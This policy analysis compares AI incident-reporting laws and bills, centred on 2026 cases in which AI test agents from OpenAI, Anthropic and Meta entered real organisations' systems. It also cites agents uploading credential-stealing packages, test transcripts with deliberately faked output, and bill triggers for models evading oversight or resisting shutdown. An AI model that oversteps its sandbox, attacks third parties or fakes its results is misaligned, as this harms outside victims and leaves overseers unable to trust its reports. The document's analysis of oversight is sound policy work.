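If a court reads the AI Act's definition of a serious incident literally, the Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside it, much as it does under California's law. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, EU law doesn't treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and no public evidence suggests a serious breach of fundamental rights. The intrusion did no physical damage, so it probably didn't cause serious harm to property either.

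The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, and on that reading the intrusion qualified. OpenAI signed the Code, and if it became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, its first report was due by July 25.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, confirms that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. This is only weak evidence that the European rules work better than California's, because OpenAI had already announced the incident publicly and had little to lose by notifying the authorities. LawAI suggests that the duty to notify arose because a released model took part. If so, the duty depended on the model responsible for about a twentieth of the activity.

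OpenAI's handling of other incidents is less encouraging. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly by the end of the month. The companies may then have to argue in detail about whether the Act covers models that are being tested.

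### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger a report. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

He is probably correct about reporting. SB 1047's reportable incidents included a model acting in a way no user had requested and the failure of an important control, and the Hugging Face case involved both. To be reportable, an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a disastrous cyberattack on infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that this one did, but it would have had to argue that hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers did not affect the risk of a serious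 cyberattack. Because the bill covered only models above a set size, it would still have been unclear whether it covered the internal model.

The 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public statement. The bill would have helped mainly in May, because the 72 hours started once a company had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. It is much less clear whether one agent on the internet in late May would have met the test of increased risk.

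It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. The bill prohibited some uses of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm but, according to the California Legislature's official summary, exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. OpenAI was training and evaluating, though the state could have argued, mostly with hindsight, that an evaluation with this sandbox wasn't reasonable. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that would not have helped until OpenAI noticed the problem. Yearly outside audits, due to start in January 2026, had the best chance of making a difference, if an auditor had asked how staff passed on warnings about a model's behavior.

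Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators promised a package of bills at a second oversight hearing on October 27.

### The other intrusions, and the ones nobody has found

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the models had not broken out of the test environment. An outside contractor had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no connection. The organizations' names were very similar to those of the invented targets in the tests.

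Guru first said that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, and later that Claude had realized it had internet access. Both can be true if Claude thought the real companies were part of the test. Such a mistake matters for a legal definition, because a model that attacks a third party by mistake hasn't deceived its developer and may not count as out of control either. At least one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 might have excluded that case regardless of harm.

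Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to another organization's production systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these events either.

| Event | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The victim detected and announced it; OpenAI identified its own models five days later |
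| Three organizations entered by Anthropic's models | Anthropic searched old logs because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| Intrusion by Meta's systems | Meta's own disclosure |
| German website, May | Reuters |

The public learned of none of these incidents through a mandatory report. GovAI similarly credits public knowledge of the recent incidents as a whole to independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents breached. These cases are good evidence that the legal triggers have gaps, because anyone can compare the known facts with the text of a statute, and one clear example is enough to show a gap.

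The disclosed intrusions are poor evidence of how common such events are. Anthropic found about one intrusion for every 47,000 logs it searched, but that figure covers only its own hacking tests and the intrusions its staff recognized. Hugging Face had AI tools watching its network and people who could reconstruct the attack within hours. A small business might have noticed only a few odd logins and changed its passwords. KQED noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't rule out incidents at those companies, and Meta disclosed an intrusion within three weeks.

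## June to December 2026: proposals to lower the reporting threshold

The first bill with a much lower reporting threshold predates the Hugging Face intrusion. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas, had a text ready on June 23, 2026, seventeen days before one of OpenAI's agents found the exposed credentials. A second federal bill, a request from OpenAI and several other proposals followed between July and December. None had become law by early December. The only new frontier AI law of those months, in Illinois, kept California's requirement of death or injury.

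### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give a company seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these has occurred:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
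- unauthorized access to a model's weights, a theft, an attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or an attempt by the model itself to copy them out;
- a capability that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- a capability that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them;
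- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, if the company believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety;
- a near miss involving any of the above;
- anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by rule.

No item on the list requires an injury. Three are triggered by a model's capabilities, so a company could have to file a report because of a test result alone. SB 53 briefly had a similar trigger in July 2025, but it relied on danger thresholds that each company would have set for itself. Moran's bill names the capabilities, although the company still has to judge whether one "could pose serious risks."

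The near-miss item covers only events that were reasonably likely to happen and would have been serious, but that failed to happen only for reasons "unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as luck or a third party's actions. It doesn't apply if a company's own monitor cuts off an escaping model, because the safeguard worked. This sensibly separates good design from luck, but a regulator would also learn something from an escape that got past four safeguards and failed at the fifth.

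Most of those escapes would be reportable anyway under the first item, which has no minimum level of seriousness. The lack of a minimum is the bill's main weakness. Ryan Greenblatt and his colleagues counted over 90 transcripts with deliberately faked output from one set of OpenAI's tests, and the first item would have covered them. The bill requires the Commerce Department to minimize "undue reporting burden," so the department could let companies group such cases into one filing, but it would be better to write that into the law.

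The bill excludes behavior in an evaluation only if the behavior arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. OpenAI would have had trouble relying on this exclusion in July. It released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, the day before the agents found Hugging Face's credentials, and it had not designed the test to elicit attacks on other companies.

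Commerce would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to tell them about other reports. The bill requires companies to report imminent dangers in less than seven days, but leaves the exact deadline to the department. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The bill also restricts the use of a company's report against that company.

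### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill in late July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, but stolen weights and loss of control of a model would count even if they did not result in "death or bodily injury." The other two kinds are almost unchanged, so deception by a model would still count only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

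A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too.

The bill divides developers into three tiers:

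| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a public report on each new model |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a safety framework, a yearly outside audit and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
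| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded startup with no sales would still have to report incidents. California also requires such startups to report, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company in any tier could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

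The bill also fixes part of California's rule on internal use. A company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly. The company must also summarize "an assessment" of the risk, rather than "any assessment" as in California, so it arguably couldn't avoid the duty by never making an assessment.

Deleting these words creates a new problem, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control." Under SB 53, an event is serious enough to report if it causes an injury. Without that requirement, the phrase could cover anything from a model copying itself onto a foreign server to an agent working for a minute after being told to stop. A definition based on whether the model got past a technical limit set by its developer would be easier to apply.

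The Act would also replace state rules on incident reporting, so no state could set a lower threshold. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but a mistake in the federal definition would apply in every state.

A new Congress begins on January 3, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the two federal bills haven't passed by then, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

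### Illinois kept the injury test

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so legislators couldn't have known about the summer's most famous incident when they passed the bill. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's definition, including the condition that stolen weights lead to death or bodily injury. Illinois was the third state to adopt a definition that would exclude most of the summer's events.

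The law is stricter in other ways. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, large developers must undergo independent audits, and companies must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to include incident reporting among the later duties. Illinois may therefore have a year to lower its threshold before companies have to report under it.

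### What OpenAI asked for

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, which it supported only after Newsom signed it. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI described as behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

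This wording fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely but covers few other incidents. It doesn't require an injury, and "could" might cover a failed attack. But it doesn't cover a person stealing a model's weights, because that isn't conduct by a model. It also might not cover a model that disables its developer's own monitoring, because that may not involve a third party.

The extension to training is useful because SB 53 covers incidents during internal use only if they involve a frontier model, and a model halfway through training may not yet have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The first warning signs at OpenAI came in May, while the company was still training the internal model.

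Critics suspected the request was partly self-serving. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Fortune that the burden of extra staff and monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers and could become a "moat" around OpenAI. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had made much the same argument about smaller developers a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot."

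The objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and computing power, and had delayed its research. An incident report takes a few days of staff time and is due only when something has gone wrong. Only about half a dozen companies work at the scale SB 53 covers, and none of them is small. The concern about small firms would be much stronger if California also lowered the coverage threshold.

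OpenAI made the request shortly before California's legislative session ended, and SB 53's definition of an incident had not changed by the start of December.

### GovAI's brief and California's new bill

In September, GovAI recommended that mandatory reporting cover both near misses and the incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its other proposals mostly concern what happens after a report arrives. The near-miss recommendation would matter most in California, because SB 53 already covers internal incidents but usually requires an injury. The recommendation on internal incidents would matter most in the EU, where it is unclear whether the law covers a model the company never releases. The hardest part to write into law is how close a miss has to be, and GovAI's policy brief doesn't offer statutory language for it.

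California's government moved in the same direction. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, included "expanded safety incident reporting." *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act on legislation quickly after taking office in January.

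Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had described the "gaping holes" in SB 53 at the August hearing, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7. The bill would rewrite SB 53, including its provisions on critical safety incidents, and extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, notes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. If the bill keeps SB 53's test for deception, this change alone could make more events reportable, because a model that hid its work on a successor from its developer would be easier to connect to a catastrophic risk.

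The state's attorney general and the Assembly speaker support AB 1, so it has a better chance of passing than most newly introduced bills. But Newsweek reports that lawmakers are considering a federal draft for the next Congress that would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Five events under eight sets of rules

The table below shows whether each law or proposal would require an incident report. It assumes that the rules cover the company and the model, and that the company knows all the facts. For OpenAI's request, it also assumes that a company would have to report any serious incidents its monitoring found.

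| | Hugging Face intrusion | Stolen weights, no known injury | Model evades monitoring, no damage | Breakout stopped inside the company | Dangerous capability found in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| SB 53 | Probably not | No | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
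| Moran's bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| OpenAI's request | Yes | No | No | Arguable | No |
| GovAI's recommendations | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |

The case for a lower threshold is easiest to make for stolen weights. Both federal bills would require a report, and so does the EU Act as the Commission reads it, while SB 53 requires no report until someone is hurt. The entry for GovAI is "probably" because a theft isn't quite a near miss. The thieves still have the copy, so harm may come later.

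Whether the contained breakout must be reported depends much more on each bill's wording. Under SB 1047, it would have depended on whether the breakout raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, it depends on whether the developer lost control, and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it stopped within minutes. Moran's bill avoids both arguments by requiring a report of the attempt itself, which is also why it would produce so many reports.

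Only Moran's bill makes a dangerous test result reportable in itself. Under other rules, the result might appear in another document, such as the EU's model report or a quarterly summary. Those documents would usually arrive later, and a summary might leave the result out.

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the new deadlines would have added little if the reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A report would have been due by July 23 under the FRONTIER Act and July 27 under Moran's bill, but OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the internal team's observations had counted as knowledge by the end of May, the deadlines would have been June 3 and June 7, about five weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would have required the June 3 report only if an agent reaching the internet counted as a loss of control.

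### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They started with 27 possible factors from AI laws and from rules on health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight criteria. An official would apply the criteria in order to decide if an incident needed international attention:

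1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads straight to escalation.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
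5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Did it do irreversible damage that spreads across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The possible results were "escalate," "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard." Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten publicly reported cases, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

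| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Spying by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; mass sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked propaganda planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
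| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems reportedly used by Israel; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear AI cause. The order of the questions can exclude a near miss. In the ricin plot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed at the first question and never reached the last. In the school shooting, AI might have helped detect the danger but didn't help cause it.

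From the exercise and their reading of current laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that lead governments to miss events.

SB 53 and the EU Act make most reports depend on whether harm resulted, but a developer may know that its model weights have left its systems, or that a model helped someone work on a weapon, without ever learning what happened next. The study quotes California's whistleblower definition, which includes property damage. The definition that governs companies' reports is narrower, so the criticism applies even more strongly to it.

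Judging each incident alone can understate the harm. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate as a moderate harm even though the whole series was severe. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this by requiring firms to add up related computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule might have helped at OpenAI, where the people who handled the July outage didn't connect it with the warning signs from May.

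A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether a model has violated EU laws on fundamental rights. SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are clear, but so high that they miss smaller serious events, such as a breach affecting 10,000 people. DORA's thresholds are also numerical, but lower. They include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

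Some harms are continuous rather than discrete events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This did not happen on a particular day, so a reporting trigger based on the existence of harm would either fire permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report abnormal rises, much as banks monitor fraud losses. No AI company publishes data good enough for this yet.

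### When to require a report before harm

Gomez and colleagues justify reporting to a government before harm occurs when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organization can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. They don't argue that every close call should be reported.

Theft of model weights easily meets the last condition, because the developer sees the theft and somebody else sees the consequences. It probably meets the first, since copies spread quickly. Whether it meets the second depends on the model. Theft of a model that can break into hospital networks is much worse than theft of one that can write good marketing copy, which is mostly a commercial problem. A breakout that a company stops on its own network does not clearly meet any of the conditions, but it could still trigger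 an alert under the study's near-miss criterion.

The third criterion is modelled on the World Health Organization's rules on disease. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, and officials don't first have to estimate how far it will spread. The equivalent list for AI consists of help with a weapon of mass destruction, the removal of model weights, and loss of developer control.

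A short list like this is the best answer to the complaint about vague triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress had left much of the definition to an agency. The FRONTIER Act should avoid some of that delay because its list is in the statute and theft of weights needs little further explanation.

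The comparison with smallpox is weaker for loss of control, because no test can confirm that a developer has lost control of a model the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. In the stress test, Gomez and colleagues classed the coding agent's attack on the software maintainer as a loss-of-control case, but it produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the operator or the model.

Ten cases are enough to show that these gaps exist, but not how common the missed events are. All ten were already public, so the test couldn't include incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed. It also included no ordinary, harmless events, so it can't show how many of those would be wrongly reported to governments under the criteria. That number matters most for judging whether governments would receive too many reports.

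Gomez and colleagues also wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They applied the law as it stood in April 2026, before the summer's intrusions. The Hugging Face case would be a useful addition, and it should go straight to escalation under the third criterion even though nobody was hurt.

### The case for keeping the law narrow

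Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the libertarian Reason Foundation defended the law's modest scope in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The piece argues that a law based on disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. It also warns that reports can become a formality. For example, large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and this routine paperwork could bury the few warnings that matter.

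That is a good argument against frequent filings with little in them, but a weaker one against reporting stolen weights or an intrusion. A company has nothing to file until one of these occurs, and after July 2026 it is hard to call them hypothetical. Reason also wrote that the test of SB 53 would be the value of the information it produced. When legislators asked about the intrusions in August, the state knew about them from voluntary announcements. A law can require such reports and still be narrow in Reason's sense, with no licensing or technical mandates.

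### Who would have to report

Lowering the reporting threshold would not extend the law to companies and models it doesn't cover. SB 53's coverage threshold excludes any model trained with less than 10^26 operations. It may have excluded OpenAI's internal model, and it probably excluded at least one of the Anthropic models involved in the other intrusions.

According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25 operations, the same level as the EU's. By the estimates CSIS used, this would have added about fifteen models in May 2026 to the three already above 10^26. The number of companies covered would grow less than the number of models, since one developer may have trained several of them.

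Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. More models exceed it each year as training runs grow, while better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Reason estimates that this efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, in about four and a half years a model as capable as today's 10^26 models would need a tenth of the computation and would fall below the threshold.

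The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. Moran's bill is more flexible because Commerce would choose which models to cover, giving particular weight to what they can do. But nobody would have to report until Commerce had made that choice, for which the bill allows 180 days. A capability test would also require someone to know what a model could do before deciding whether the law applied.

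In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang argue that computing power is the wrong measure for AI agents. They propose looking at how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has. Their most worrying example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Such a worm could cause serious damage without using a frontier model.

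Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also pose a problem for most of these proposals, which assume that developers see the early signs of danger. Gomez and colleagues favor mandatory reporting by developers because developers usually see these signs and have the least reason to disclose them. But the developer of an open model sees almost nothing once people run it on their own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, which could include the companies that build agents from a model and those that deploy them.

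In California, trade groups objected in 2025 that developers couldn't report incidents in products they didn't control. A supply-chain duty addresses that objection by requiring reports from those who can see the incident. But the number of companies with a duty to report could rise from about half a dozen to many thousands, which makes the cost to small firms a serious objection. Most would have no safety staff and wouldn't know whether an odd log entry was a near miss. Matias and Zhang suggest shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. For the smallest companies, the list of reportable events would probably also have to be very short, perhaps just an agent entering a system without permission.

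A less burdensome option is to require a company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents involving any of its models, whatever their size. None of the 2026 bills clearly does this. The change would cover the smaller Anthropic model and remove the doubt about OpenAI's internal one, without extending the law to new companies.

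## What lower thresholds have produced in aviation, medicine, road safety and banking

Lower thresholds produce more reports, and critics fear that AI regulators would receive more than they could use. AI has produced little evidence on this so far, but US agencies have collected reports of near misses, malfunctions and suspicions in other industries for decades. Pilots and other aviation workers send NASA more than 100,000 reports a year, although no law requires them to. Banks and other financial firms send the Treasury almost 5 million reports of suspicious activity a year. Treasury officials now complain that the rules too often measure success by volume, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

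### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

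The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. The system has no minimum threshold, so pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think was unsafe. They sent about 400 reports a month at first and now generally send more than 10,000 a month.

Two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter, and NASA eventually destroys the original. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA can't order anyone to act, but it alerts an organization that can fix the problem, such as an airport or the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

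Most alerts concern small problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern, and promised to correct them. Some alerts reveal little, such as one about Charlotte airport that turned out to concern a ramp controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions.

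In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. Researchers can also look for patterns in the reports that don't lead to alerts. NASA says its reporting system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. This is NASA's account of its own program, and the agency concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

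A system like this also needs people to read the reports. An older article by the news organization InvestigateWest found that NASA fully processed only about 20 percent of them. The director at the time said funding had been flat since 1997.

### Does immunity increase reporting?

A pilot who reports to NASA gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

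- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can show this slip and avoid the penalty. The immunity covers near misses but not accidents, and it gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes.

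It is hard to show how much immunity increases reporting. The most striking figures come from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 promising confidentiality and immunity to aviation staff who reported their mistakes. Reports to the Danish air traffic control service rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in its first year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked there. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so the increase is good evidence for the measures as a whole, though not for immunity alone.

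American experience suggests that who receives the reports also matters, because a promise of leniency is more credible when the recipient can't punish anyone. The FAA started its own reporting program in May 1975 and handed it to NASA within a year. It had recognized that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

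Immunity may also matter less when nobody is to blame. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. An AI company whose agents have broken into another company has much more to be ashamed of than a pilot who has hit a bird.

### Medical devices

Since 1984, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers to report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again. For example, if a software fault stops an infusion pump and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer has to consider what would probably happen if nobody noticed. If a similar fault has already killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it could do so again.

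Of all these schemes, this one has the trigger closest to a mandatory near-miss rule for AI. It would require Alder, the imaginary AI developer, to ask what its model would probably have done on the internet if the monitor had not cut the connection. But people could still disagree about what counts as "likely", and AI companies have much less experience than pump manufacturers of what happens when their products fail.

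Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) counted 4.4 million initial reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, or about 1.3 million a year. Malfunctions made up 65 percent of them and deaths 0.3 percent. Of all the reports, 71 percent are known to have arrived within 30 days, almost 14 percent were late, and the rest lacked a usable date.

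Despite this volume of reports, the FDA has missed many device problems. In 1986 Congress's audit office found that fewer than 1 percent of the device problems in the hospitals it studied had reached the agency. Manufacturers can report only what they hear about, and hospitals often didn't tell them. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but let them choose whether to report malfunctions. A low threshold for manufacturers doesn't help much if the people who see the faults have no reason to report them.

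To reduce paperwork, the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries of well-known device problems. These summaries did not appear in its main public database, so surgeons who searched it saw only part of a device's record. In 2019, after Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this practice, the agency ended the program and published more than 5 million old reports. Grouping similar events is still sensible, and the EU's financial rules require something like it.

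### Automated driving

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covered driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

Companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or was taken to hospital, if it involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed. They also had to send monthly reports of all other driverless-car crashes they knew about, even if the only damage was a scratched bumper.

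The first data covered about ten months and included 130 crashes of driverless cars, 108 of which caused no injuries. They also included 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of which involved Teslas. This did not show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road and those cars sent it crash data automatically, while some competitors relied on customers to report crashes. A company that monitors its products well can therefore look worse than one that doesn't, and public comparisons of AI companies would have the same problem.

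Some reports of harmless crashes were useful. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, partly because of reports that its robotaxis had hit gates, chains and other obvious obstacles at low speed. Nobody had been hurt in these collisions, so a rule that required reports only of injuries would have missed the pattern. A year later Waymo issued a recall of about 1,200 vehicles to record a software update it had already made.

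The order's low threshold and short deadline also produced a prompt report that omitted the most important fact. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had struck her, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024 and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

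NHTSA raised the thresholds in June 2025. Companies now had five days to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed, and they had to report minor driverless crashes only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000.

These changes removed some trivial reports but made the data harder to compare over time. The number of reported driver-assistance crashes could fall after June 2025 even if the cars were no safer. An analyst can partly correct for this by removing the old crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, since the reports record towing, airbags and injuries separately. The $1,000 rule is harder to apply to old reports, which record whether there was property damage but not how much it cost to repair. An AI agency that expects to change its threshold should therefore collect the underlying facts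 from the start, not just the company's conclusion that an event qualified.

### Banking

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money, is meant to evade the rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. They usually have 30 days to file and must not tell the customer. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Casinos, money-transfer companies and other financial firms have similar duties.

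FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Financial firms also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which require no suspicion. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45 percent of that year's suspicious activity reports to the ten largest filers.

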